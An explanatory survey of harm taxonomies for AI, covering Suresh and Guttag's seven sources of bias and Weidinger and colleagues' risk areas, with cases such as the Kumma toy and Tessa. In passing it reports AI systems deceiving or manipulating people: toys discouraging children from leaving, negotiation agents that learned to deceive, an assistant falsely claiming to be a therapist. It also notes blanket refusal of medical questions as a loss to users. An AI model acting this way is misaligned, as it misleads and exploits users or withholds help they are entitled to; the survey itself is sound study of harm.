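# Harm frameworks for generative AI: what the main taxonomies include, what they assume, and how they are adapted to new uses

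## What a harm framework is, and the terms it uses

A harm framework is an organised account of the ways an AI system can hurt people. Its core is a taxonomy, an ordered list of categories with definitions. The list usually has two or more levels, so a broad heading such as "privacy" covers narrower entries such as leaked medical records. The framework adds an explanation of how harms come about, or a procedure for finding them. Developers use frameworks to plan tests, and regulators or affected people can use them to question what a developer has built.

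A team about to release a chatbot may have a few weeks to test it, while the number of possible conversations is practically unlimited. The testers will look for harms that somebody has already listed, such as insults aimed at ethnic groups or instructions for making weapons. If the list doesn't include users becoming dependent on the chatbot, probably nobody will write a test for it. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that their own taxonomy carries this risk, since any classification can lead people to act on some issues and neglect others. They built it because existing research on harm was scattered and used different words for similar things, which made it hard for practitioners to use, particularly those working on large generative models with many uses.

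### Harm, risk, source and failure mode

Suppose a supermarket offers a chatbot that suggests recipes. A customer mentions a nut allergy and asks for ideas. Some minutes later, the chatbot gives them a recipe for a sauce thickened with ground almonds. The customer makes it, eats it and ends up in hospital.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) defines harm as an outcome that negatively affects people and their interests. It helps to use the word only for outcomes that have already happened, such as the customer's allergic reaction. Before the customer ate the sauce, there was only a risk, which is a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and size. A supermarket comparing risks might therefore worry more about a hospital stay in one in a million conversations than about a bland soup in one in ten.

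The source of harm is the step in building or using a system that introduces the cause of the harm. The sauce could be the result of inadequate testing, if the developers tried only single questions and so never saw how the chatbot handles a condition that a user mentions early and does not repeat. It could also be the result of training data in which recipes seldom named allergens. A failure mode is the specific way the system then goes wrong, which in this case is that the chatbot's later answers did not account for the allergy.

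The remedy for a harm depends on its source, as Suresh and Guttag illustrate with two invented cases in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021). In the first, a medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. The training data included too few women, so the results for women improve when she adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model. In the second, her co-worker uses people's ratings of job candidates to train a model that predicts from a résumé whether a candidate is suitable, and finds that it favours men. He also adds more examples of women, but nothing changes because the human ratings were skewed and the new ones have the same skew.

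The term "failure mode" comes from safety engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis, an engineer lists the functions of a component or the steps of a process, asks how each can go wrong, and traces the cause and impact of each fault. Li and colleagues extend the term beyond the machinery to the people and institutions around a system. In their usage, a fraud committed with a voice generator that works perfectly still has a failure mode, which is malicious use. Unlike the engineers, they start from reports of things that have already gone wrong and reason back, without access to the system's parts.

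Published work separates these terms less clearly. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, point out that writers on AI use "harm" sometimes for what a system does, sometimes for the effect on people, and sometimes for wider effects on society, and they cite several well-known taxonomies as examples. To separate these meanings, they use speech act theory, which distinguishes what a speaker does in saying something, such as asking for the salt, from what it brings about, such as someone passing the salt. In the supermarket's case, the almond recipe is a behaviour and the allergic reaction is its effect, so a test that counts bad recipes measures only the behaviour.

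Harm and risk can also be hard to tell apart. One incident that Li and colleagues classified involved a chatbot that convinced its user to have a dog put down. They could not establish whether the decision was wrong, so they assumed the worst case and recorded a harm. Any count of AI harms is likely to include some entries like this.

### One model in two settings

Whether a model's behaviour does harm often depends on who is using it. In November 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, published tests of Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. According to the OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), the bear ran on GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI also offered to adults through ChatGPT. The same instructions for lighting a match can be useful to an adult using ChatGPT and dangerous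 to a small child talking to the bear.

Walker, in *FoloToy AI toy bear 'Kumma' speaks of sex, knives and pills*, describes conversations about knives and sex that startled the testers and were less mild than those about matches. AFP reports that the testers had raised one of the sexual topics themselves, but the bear immediately replied in detail, and other conversations of up to an hour became even more graphic. PIRG found a risk in the sense above, since its researchers, not a child, held the conversations. The OECD entry nevertheless describes the bear as having provided children with dangerous instructions, a confusion of risk with harm that careful terms should prevent.

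OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI responded by suspending FoloToy for violating its policies. According to AFP, FoloToy's website later listed a chatbot from ByteDance's Coze platform instead. The new model may behave better or worse, but the user is still a child, and somebody has to test the toy with the new model from the beginning.

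A harm is sociotechnical when it arises from a technical system together with the people and institutions around it, rather than from either alone. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) connects this idea with a change in safety engineering. Older methods came from industries that handled hazardous materials in constrained settings. Engineers checked each component separately and judged the whole system by the combined results. This works poorly where people and software interact freely, because the system can cause damage even when every component passes its check.

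Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and the US National Eating Disorders Association promoted it as a resource. Michigan Public (2023) attributes the chatbot's weight-loss advice to AI capabilities that came later. Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, said Tessa advised her to count calories and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, according to Global News' *Eating disorder AI chatbot disabled after giving out weight-loss advice*. Many diet apps give similar advice to people who want to lose weight, but it can worsen the illness of someone with an eating disorder. Morris reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (2023) that the association took Tessa offline.

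Selbst and colleagues named the "portability trap" in 2019. Researchers fall into it when they carry a tool built for one social context into another, where it misleads or does harm. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) gives the example of fairness methods that treat decisions about loans like decisions about detention before trial. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) extends the warning to cultures, since ideas of fairness differ between them. Harm frameworks carry the same risk, for example when a toymaker borrows a list of harms written for adults' chatbots.

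### Allocative and representational harm

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach introduced the most influential distinction between types of harm in *The Problem With Bias*, a paper for SIGCIS's 2017 conference on the history of computing, *Measure, Model, Mix*. Crawford presented the distinction to a much larger audience that December in a keynote at the machine learning conference then known as NIPS.

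An allocative harm occurs when a system denies a person or group an opportunity or a resource. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reports Crawford's hypothetical example of a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a social group in a way that demeans, stereotypes or erases it, whether or not anyone loses a resource. Crawford gave the real example of Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. The label was harmful because it repeated an old racist comparison.

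The distinction filled a gap in fairness research. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that much of the foundational work had dealt with allocation, in areas such as employment, finance and housing. Software that describes images or processes language does not usually allocate jobs or loans, but its output can change how people see a social group. A researcher who examined only decisions about resources would have missed what was wrong with the photo label. Suresh and Guttag suggest that allocation had received most of the attention because people can measure it and more readily recognise it as harmful.

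One type of harm can lead to the other. Crawford cited a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names associated with Black people brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant may see the advertisement and choose someone else. *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) stresses Crawford's further point that depicting Black people as inherently more criminal is a harm even if it affects no hiring decision.

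Representational harm is harder to define, partly because it often has no single victim. Katzman and colleagues hold that it concerns a group's standing and so affects every member. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) contrasts allocative harms, which resemble transactions, with representational harms, which gradually affect beliefs and attitudes. It attributes five sub-types to the 2017 paper, including stereotyping, denigration, under-representation and the failure to recognise that a group exists.

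Researchers still have more measures for allocative harm than for representational harm. The review *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists 198 for the first and 104 for the second. The reviewers classified each measure by the purpose its original paper described, and similar measures of disparity appear under both headings. The counts are therefore better evidence of what researchers set out to study than of how well they can detect either type of harm.

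### Three questions that organise the frameworks

Some authors classify harms by where they originate. Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of harm, from data collection to the model's use. This helps engineers find what to repair, but it is less useful for predicting who will be harmed, a weakness that Shelby and colleagues find in taxonomies of system failure generally.

Other frameworks start with a kind of system, such as language models or image-captioning programs, and list the harms it may cause. This gives a team responsible for a single model a list that fits its work. Shelby and colleagues see this approach as harder to apply to products such as search engines and social media, where several models run at once and much depends on how people use the result.

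The remaining approach is to ask who is hurt and how. Shelby and colleagues use it themselves and identify five types of harm, which can apply to a loan system as well as to a chatbot. But types this broad give an engineer little idea of what caused a harm.

For the almond sauce, the answers to the three questions would be a gap in testing, unsafe advice from a chatbot, and a physical injury to a customer. All three are correct, and none can be worked out from the other two. For each incident they study, Li and colleagues therefore record what the harm was, how it came about and who suffered it. Researchers also disagree about what belongs on such lists.

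### How generative AI differs from predictive systems

Suresh and Guttag's running example is a system for approving loans. It takes facts such as an applicant's income and debts and returns a score between 0 and 1, which the lender turns into a decision. Evaluators can count how often the system made the mistake of turning down someone who deserved the loan or recommending someone who did not repay.

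Weidinger and colleagues define generative systems as those that produce novel output instead of analysing existing data. The output may be text, images, audio or video, and there is seldom one right answer to compare it with. A list of forbidden outputs can also miss harms that depend on context. In an example that Weidinger and colleagues borrow from earlier research, the caption "these smell bad" is harmless beside a photograph of a skunk but may be harassment beside a photograph of a group of people. A reviewer who checked captions and photographs separately could approve both.

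A loan model also has one use, whereas a toymaker and a supermarket can build on the same language model for purposes its developer never considered. This makes allocative harm harder to trace, because a generated text usually deprives someone of a job or a loan only after another person acts on it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that researchers rarely benchmark such real-world disparities. Generative AI may also harm different people. In most of the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues examined, the harm reached people other than the user, while an earlier analysis of AI incidents in general had found mostly harm to users. Both results rest on publicly reported incidents, which may not be typical.

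Finally, a conversation can go on for months, whereas a loan decision is a single event. In PIRG's report, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), testers describe two toys that at times discouraged them from leaving when they said they had to go. One such reply matters little, but hearing it every evening may harm a child, and a test of single answers would miss that effect. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that some effects require studies that follow users over time. As Li and colleagues concede of their own data, incident databases are a poor substitute because they record single events, and a harm that accumulates doesn't happen on a particular day that someone could report.

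## Suresh and Guttag: seven sources of harm in building and using a model

Suresh and Guttag wrote their framework for predictive systems such as the loan model. They were dissatisfied with the common explanation that such systems do harm because "the data is biased". That explanation treats a dataset as a given, although people decided whom to include and what to record about them. It also ignores later choices, such as how developers test a model and what users do with its results. Their seven sources of harm therefore cover the whole process of building and using a model.

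*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019) lists six sources of harm, and the 2021 version adds learning bias as a seventh. One system can have several of these sources. Suresh and Guttag call each source a "bias" because other researchers did, though they admit that the word already has too many meanings.

### The seven sources in order

Historical bias can arise even when developers sample and measure perfectly, because the world they record is unfair. The paper's example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and are computed from large collections of text. Embeddings place "nurse" near words for women and "engineer" near words for men, and those computed from one decade's text reflect that decade's stereotypes. The paper's 2019 version used image search as the example instead. In 2018, 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives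 were women, so image results for "CEO" that showed 5% women would have been accurate. Suresh and Guttag leave it to the people affected, among others, to judge whether those results would also have been harmful.

Representation bias means that the data contains too little about some of the people or things the model will be used on. Developers may have sampled the wrong population, for instance by taking records from Boston for a model that will be used in Indianapolis. Even a perfect sample can contain too few members of a small group, such as pregnant people among adults aged 18 to 40. Suresh and Guttag's example is ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of the photographs came from the United States and only 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on them was worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from India or Pakistan.

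Measurement bias can arise when developers cannot observe something directly, such as creditworthiness or criminality, and measure a proxy instead. COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, used arrests as a proxy for crime. Police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes ProPublica's analysis of defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend within two years. COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of the Black defendants in this group high-risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants.

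That gap alone doesn't prove measurement bias. When recorded reoffending rates differ between two groups, an imperfect score whose high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups can't also have the same false alarm rate and the same miss rate for both. Darapaneni and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated population. But policing also affects the recorded rates, so this result doesn't show that the proxy is unbiased either.

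Aggregation bias arises when developers fit one model to groups for whom the same information means different things. Patton and colleagues studied Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago and hired people from the community to interpret them. Some phrases that looked aggressive were lyrics by a local rapper, which a general language tool would have misread. The 2019 version of Suresh and Guttag's paper used the example of HbA1c, a blood measurement used to monitor diabetes, whose levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups. A single model may therefore suit no group well, even if the data includes equal numbers from each.

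Learning bias occurs when developers' training choices widen gaps in a model's performance. For example, engineers may shrink a model to make it cheaper to run. Hooker and colleagues found that this can reduce accuracy most on types of examples that are rare in the data, because a smaller model retains mainly the frequent patterns. Training methods that protect privacy can have a similar effect.

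Evaluation bias occurs when the test data does not represent the people the model will be used on, so developers miss its faults. Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018 that commercial face-analysis systems performed far worse on dark-skinned women, who appeared in only 7.4% of the images in one common benchmark and 4.4% in another. A system could fail on all of those images and still score above 92% on either benchmark. Many developers compare their models on the same benchmarks, so a poor benchmark can mislead a whole field.

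Deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem a model was meant to solve and the way people use it. For example, courts have used risk scores, which predict future crime, to help decide how long a sentence should be. Even an accurate score may be a bad reason for a longer sentence.

### The pipeline in symbols

Suresh and Guttag also describe the process as a series of functions. X is the facts that should ideally inform a prediction, and Y is the outcome to predict. A sampling function *s* selects some members of the target population. A function *r* then converts X into measured features X′, and a function *t* converts Y into recorded labels Y′. For a loan, *t* might replace "is creditworthy" with "repaid an earlier loan". Developers would like to learn the relation between X and Y, but they actually learn a function *f* from X′ to Y′.

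Next, an evaluation function *k* computes how well *f* performs on test data, which may come from a separate process with its own sampling and measurement. Finally, somebody makes a decision *d* about a new case *x*, using the model's output together with other information *z*:

*d* = *h*(*f*(*x*), *z*)

A judge who reads a risk score and then hears the defendant's lawyer is part of *h*. Each source of harm has a place in this sequence.

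| Source | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| Historical bias | X and Y themselves, across the whole population |
| Representation bias | the choice of target population, or *s* |
| Measurement bias | *r* or *t* |
| Aggregation bias | *f*, when one function has to serve groups that differ |
| Learning bias | *f*, through the objective and method of training |
| Evaluation bias | *k*, or the data on which it is computed |
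| Deployment bias | *h* |

The symbols make it easier to see which problems a fix can address. Collecting more data changes *s* but not *r* or *t*, and a new training objective cannot add people missing from the data.

The two versions differ on historical bias. In 2019 Suresh and Guttag placed it at *r* and *t*, and concluded that changes to *s* would probably not help. In 2021 they moved it to X and Y, and added that deliberately uneven sampling might help because it can produce a dataset without the undesirable pattern. They offer no checklist of repairs, because a checklist would suggest that a complete set exists.

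### Heart attacks and hiring, with numbers

An example with invented numbers shows why the medical researcher's extra data worked and her co-worker's did not. Suppose her records cover 900 heart attacks in men and 100 in women. Forty of the women had no chest pain, too few for the model to learn what such attacks look like. It misses 10% of attacks in men and 35% in women. After she adds the records of 800 more women, 320 of them without chest pain, it misses only 12% of attacks in women. The labels were correct from the start, so *t* was sound and the problem was in *s*.

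Her co-worker has résumés from 1,000 men and 100 women. Suppose half of each group would do the job well. The human raters approve 90% of the suitable men but only 60% of the suitable women, and none of the unsuitable candidates. They label 450 men (45%) and 30 women (30%) as suitable. A model that uses clues to gender in the résumés to reproduce these ratings will recommend men and women at the same unequal rates.

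He now adds 900 women. The same raters approve 270 of them, which makes 300 out of 1,000, or 30% again. The larger sample narrows the margin of error from about nine percentage points to about three, but it makes him more certain of the wrong number, since the true share is 50% and nothing in his data records it. Testing the model against ratings from the same people would not reveal the problem either, because its predictions would match theirs almost perfectly. He has to change *t*, perhaps by giving candidates a sample of laboratory work and recording how well they do it.

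The medical repair also relies on *r* and *t* being sound, as any adjustment to *s* does. Suresh and Guttag point out that a diagnosis is a proxy for an illness, and that doctors underdiagnose some groups. If the hospital had failed to recognise a fifth of women's heart attacks, those cases would be labelled "no heart attack", and new records from the same hospital would repeat the error.

Real cases can be harder to classify. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a tool that Amazon built to rate applicants and later abandoned. From ten years of the company's hiring records, it had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", and when developers removed such terms, the model used other clues. They class this as historical bias, because the records accurately showed whom Amazon had hired. But if the records were supposed to show who was good at the job, it was measurement bias,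 as in the co-worker's case. The classification affects the remedy, since only a diagnosis of measurement bias leads directly to a search for better labels.

### Four assumptions that language models strain

The framework works best when developers have a definite prediction task, a label that records the right answer, and a population of future users they can describe. It also treats harm as unintended, as the title of the 2019 version made explicit.

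Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) later addressed the change in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*. Developers train foundation models on vast datasets so that others can adapt them to many tasks. Suresh and her colleagues call these models "inherently context-less" because nobody knows during training what all the eventual tasks and users will be.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text, and the label is whatever comes next. This label can be correct and still teach the model something false. If a web page recommends a useless cancer cure by name, that name is the correct label when the model reaches that point in the text. Measurement bias is hard to locate here because the label was never a proxy for truth or good advice.

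Preference training brings back a more familiar kind of label. Raters compare two answers, and developers train a second model to predict which one people prefer, then use its scores to adjust the chatbot. A quick preference is a proxy for a good answer, and it can be a poor one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on features such as length, jargon and vagueness, and found that the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations. This is not a general error rate, because the tests concentrated on these features, but it does show that a preference model can introduce errors even when most people would have judged well.

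Users add another source of harm through their prompts. Unlike a loan applicant filling in fixed fields, a chatbot user can build an assumption into the question. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks why environmental regulations harm the economy and receives a list of costs with no mention of benefits. The 2021 pipeline includes no source of harm for the new input *x*.

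Open-ended use creates the greatest difficulty. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, observe that a body of text is not a list of people, so developers have no identifiable population to check it against for gaps. Different uses also have conflicting requirements. A lender may want to exclude gender from a decision, but a doctor or someone writing an email about a conflict at work may need it, so removing it for the lender would make the model worse for the others. Two models that are each fair can also form an unfair system when combined.

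Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved their conclusion mathematically, and they still recommend tests for particular uses. This suggests applying the seven sources to a product rather than to the general model it is built on. The supermarket from the previous section, for example, can describe its customers and its recipe chatbot's purpose. Suresh and colleagues propose working at a level between the two, with shared tools and rules for a field such as clinical care or finance. This would narrow the range of harms that developers have to consider.

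### Redrawing the life cycle for generative AI

Several recent accounts add stages or sources. Maghool and Ceravolo add a pretraining stage, then one that combines fine-tuning, prompt design and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They sort 30 types of bias by origin and stage, and match them with ways to detect and reduce them. A model's developer usually collects the human feedback, but a customer may write the prompts, so knowing that a bias arose in the combined stage isn't enough to tell who should fix it.

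Darapaneni and colleagues extend the list to systems that look things up and remember their users. Retrieval bias arises when the software that selects documents for a chatbot to answer from favours well-documented subjects or widely used languages. Someone who asks about a public benefit in Santali, an Indian language with little digital text, may get an answer based on an English circular, or no answer. Memory bias arises when a system stores a mistaken guess about a person, such as "likely low income", and applies it in every later conversation. Both biases are plausible, but the support for them is mainly argument and examples.

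They also attribute the first seven entries in their list to Suresh and Guttag, but those entries include labelling bias and leave out evaluation bias. As a result, they use the face-analysis study only to illustrate unrepresentative training data, and do not explain why the benchmarks had not exposed the fault. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) does include biased benchmarks in its table of sources by stage. *ECHO* (2025) uses Suresh and Guttag's sources as starting points from which participants try to anticipate harms.

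Other researchers have tried to measure where in training a bias appears. This is possible with the language model OLMo 3 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive copies write stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times those of the pretrained model after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If half the pretrained model's characters had been women, these ratios would correspond to about 70%, 73% and 76% women.

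The result only partly fits historical bias. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, women made up a larger share in the stories than in the US workforce. But the ranking of occupations still followed old stereotypes, with secretaries the most likely to be women and carpenters the least. The example answers do not explain the shift either. They used words for women only 7.7% more often than words for men, and most mentions of the selected occupations were associated with men. Gadhia and colleagues therefore identified a stage at which the bias changed but did not find the cause.

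The pattern was different for another sort of bias, a model's tendency to repeat one answer when many are acceptable. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, put thousands of questions to OLMo 3, such as a request for a random popular butterfly. They counted a question as biased if the model gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. The share of biased questions rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8%, 46.2% and 51.5% after the later stages. Most of the added preferences disappeared when the researchers put the same question in an everyday setting. The share of questions with a persistent preference rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, so pretraining seems to account for most of the persistent preferences. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, which models largely retained when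 researchers fine-tuned them on different instructions.

Vo and colleagues offer only indirect evidence about social harm, because repeatedly naming the monarch butterfly harms nobody. Both studies of OLMo 3 had to use different prompts for the pretrained model, because it had not been trained to follow instructions. The different prompts may account for some of the first increase. In the study of occupations, the margins of error for the three later stages overlap widely, so the steady increase is less certain than the overall difference from the pretrained model.

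The choice of test also matters. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found little prejudice in language models when a prompt named a person's race but substantial bias when the person's words were in African American English, particularly in models trained with human feedback. A benchmark that always names the group could lead developers to believe that training had removed a bias when it had only made the bias harder to detect. This is evaluation bias in a new setting, since many users will reveal their background through how they write.

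### Harms that the seven sources leave out

Suresh and Guttag's framework has no separate category for deliberate misuse. Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, separates harms that a system causes from harms that users do to one another through it. An attacker can, for example, put a small piece of tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that a car's software reads it as 85. One could stretch deployment bias to cover this interference, or fraud committed with a voice generator, because the developers intended neither. But Suresh and Guttag's suggested remedies, such as interfaces that help people judge how far to trust a prediction, are for users who want to make a good decision, not for people committing fraud.

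The framework leaves out labour and the environment because it covers harm that follows from a model's results. Darapaneni and colleagues discuss, under labelling bias, *Time*'s January 2023 report that workers in Kenya were paid less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text for ChatGPT's safety filters, and that they described lasting distress. But the workers would have suffered just as much if every label had been correct, so this harm can occur even when every function in the pipeline works correctly. The same is true of harm from the electricity used to train a model. Suresh and colleagues include both data labour and environmental damage among the risks of foundation models in their 2024 paper.

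Suresh and Guttag also do not give a detailed account of who is hurt. They briefly mention allocative and representational harm and name affected groups in their examples, but they do not classify injuries or compare their severity. The medical researcher can learn from them that her sample is at fault, but she needs another kind of analysis to decide whether a missed heart attack is worse than several false alarms. Suresh and Guttag raise this problem for predictive policing, where the police may worry most about overlooking dangerous people and residents about false accusations. They advise developers to choose their measures with specialists and the people affected.

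## Weidinger and colleagues: risks of language models and three levels of testing

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) covers what could go wrong when people use large language models, whereas Suresh and Guttag identify the step at which the cause of a harm enters. Weidinger and colleagues worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which was training such models itself. They wrote the paper between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. They collected risks from research in computing, linguistics and the social sciences, from civil society groups and news reports, and from their own experience, then arranged 21 of them in six areas.

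Eleven of the risks are labelled "observed", meaning that the problem was already well documented. The other ten are "anticipated", meaning that somebody still had to establish how likely they were and in what circumstances they would matter.

| Area | How the harm arises | Observed risks | Anticipated risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or abusive patterns in its training text | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; norms that exclude people; toxic language; worse performance for some groups | None |
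| Information hazards | The model outputs private or dangerous information that its training text contains or implies | Leaking private information | Inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives a high probability to false, misleading or poor text | False or misleading information; material harm from it, as in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | None |
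| Malicious uses | People deliberately use the model to cause harm | None | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and scams; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | A product engages its user in conversation | Stereotypes in an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity | Overreliance on human-like systems; exploiting trust to obtain private information |
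| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Environmental harm from operating models; unequal access | Inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work |

The mechanisms differ in kind. Discrimination, information hazards and misinformation arise from what the model has learned from its training text. Malicious use depends on someone's intentions, and interaction harms depend on the form of the product. The mechanism for the last area explains unequal access but has little to do with the electricity that models consume.

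Because of this mixture, similar events can fall under different areas of the taxonomy. If a suicidal user asks for a method and a chatbot supplies one, Weidinger and colleagues treat the answer as an information hazard, because it is true. When medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, it replied "I think you should". Weidinger and colleagues list that case under misinformation. An engineer may well need different remedies for the two, but a crisis charity would have to search both areas to find what the taxonomy includes on suicide.

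### Private facts and probable falsehoods

Sorting by mechanism is more helpful for privacy. A model can leak private information from its training text. Carlini and colleagues sampled text from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and estimated that at least one sample in a thousand repeated training text word for word. Some samples contained personal details. Lee Luda, a chatbot from ScatterLab, gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers.

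A model can also infer private traits, such as a user's religion or sexual orientation, from the way they write, even if the training text contains nothing about them. Leaks and inferences may look the same to the user, but cleaning the training text prevents only leaks. To prevent inferences, developers have to restrict what the model does in particular applications. Even a wrong inference can harm the user, since an employer who believes it may discriminate against them.

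A language model can produce misinformation even if every false statement is removed from its training text, because it learns which text is likely rather than which is true. In an example from Weidinger and colleagues, the training text contains two true sentences, "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". The model may then give a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", which was not in the training text and may be untrue.

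They also argue that a model that is right 99% of the time can be more dangerous than one that is right half the time. People soon learn to check the less accurate model's answers, but they may act on the better model's rare errors without checking. If so, the risk depends on users' habits as well as the error rate, and developers can't learn those habits by studying the model alone.

### Conversation as a source of risk

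The user in Suresh and Guttag's framework is mostly someone who reads a score and makes a decision. Weidinger and colleagues devote a whole risk area to conversational agents, their term for systems that hold a conversation.

They begin with the risks of systems that seem human. In one invented exchange, a user says they feel anxious and sad and may need therapy, and the system replies that it is a fully qualified therapist. This false claim would do more damage in a fluent conversation than on a printed leaflet, because people tend to assume that a system that converses fluently has other human traits too, such as empathy or a stable identity. They may therefore trust it with problems it can't handle and follow its advice without checking.

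This can happen even to people who know they are talking to a machine. Kim and Sundar found in 2012 that users still responded socially to more human-like chatbots and found information from them more credible. A notice saying "I am an AI" would therefore leave the effect in place, because many users already know this. Weidinger and colleagues add that users who credit a system with intentions may also blame the system, rather than the company that built it, for a bad outcome.

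Trust can also lead people to reveal more than they otherwise would. In one example, somebody asks what to cook for dinner, and the system replies that it depends on their mood and asks how they feel. The user's answer might help with the recipe, but it also gives the company a record of their emotions, which it could use to make a product more addictive. In a 2019 study by Ischen and colleagues, people disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one.

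Alison Darcy, who founded the mental health company Woebot, has said that people often keep quiet because of stigma, and that taking the human away removes it. A chatbot may therefore draw out secrets partly because it seems human and partly because users need not fear judgement from something that isn't. Making the system sound more mechanical would weaken only the first effect.

A system can also steer a conversation without the user noticing, by choosing topics or framing a question. Lewis and colleagues trained software agents to negotiate in ordinary language, and the agents learned to deceive without being designed to. Weidinger and colleagues also compare chatbots with video recommendation systems, which researchers had found to encourage excessive use. The toys that discouraged PIRG's testers from leaving (see the first section) come close to what Weidinger and colleagues feared.

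The remaining risk in this area is that an assistant's presentation may reinforce a stereotype, which is a representational harm. In the sample exchange, a user asks "Jannine" to book a table, and the assistant replies that his wish is her command. A study of five South Korean voice assistants found that all had female voices, described themselves as beautiful, and suggested intimacy and subordination. Dinan and colleagues distinguish a system that introduces a stereotype from one that agrees with a stereotype the user introduces, and a test for one behaviour could easily miss the other.

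Only the stereotypes were labelled "observed". Most chatbots of the time did not use large language models, so the evidence on trust came from customer-service bots, laboratory studies and other technologies. Few researchers who study how people use computers had access to the most powerful models. The label "anticipated" therefore described the evidence fairly, but a developer who worked through the observed risks first would have left overreliance until later.

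### What the report excluded

Weidinger and colleagues set out the limits of their work near the beginning. They exclude:

- harms of training, which "are not discussed" apart from brief references to the environment. This leaves out the treatment of data workers and the supply of hardware;
- "risks that depend on specific applications";
- "risks that depend on multiple modalities", meaning combinations of text with other forms such as images or robotics;
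- capabilities "several years in the future", including superintelligence;
- "potential beneficial applications", and therefore any overall judgement of whether a model does more good than harm.

Some of these exclusions soon mattered in practice. In May 2023, an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. The 2021 taxonomy covers false information, but a team using it to plan tests would have tested only text. The taxonomy also has no entry for copying a person's face or voice without consent.

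Leaving out specific applications was a reasonable way to keep the list general, but many failures occur because a model is poorly suited to its use. Tessa's diet advice was dangerous because its users had eating disorders. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) argues that such taxonomies map the possible harms well but are too broad for assessing an individual product. A false statement may pose a high risk when somebody asks for political information and a low one when they are writing a story.

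Because the taxonomy leaves out training, it does not cover the Kenyan data workers whose distress *Time* reported in 2023. Its horizon of several years also proved too short. By 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI were testing whether their models would give out harmful biological information, a risk not named among the 21.

The taxonomy also omits benefits, which affects the choice of remedies. A developer can reduce bad medical advice by making a chatbot refuse all medical questions, but the taxonomy has no category for the loss to people who would have received good advice. Weidinger and colleagues recognise the general problem. They warn that a system that avoids hate speech by not responding to any mention of the Holocaust could help erase knowledge of it.

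### The taxonomy in 2022 and 2023

Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) condensed the report into a conference paper, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, and described the method in more detail. They held workshops at DeepMind where researchers tried to foresee risks, then searched the literature for any they had missed. So the taxonomy is top-down, and the workshops drew on the staff of a single developer. Weidinger and colleagues suggest adding case studies, interviews and further perspectives.

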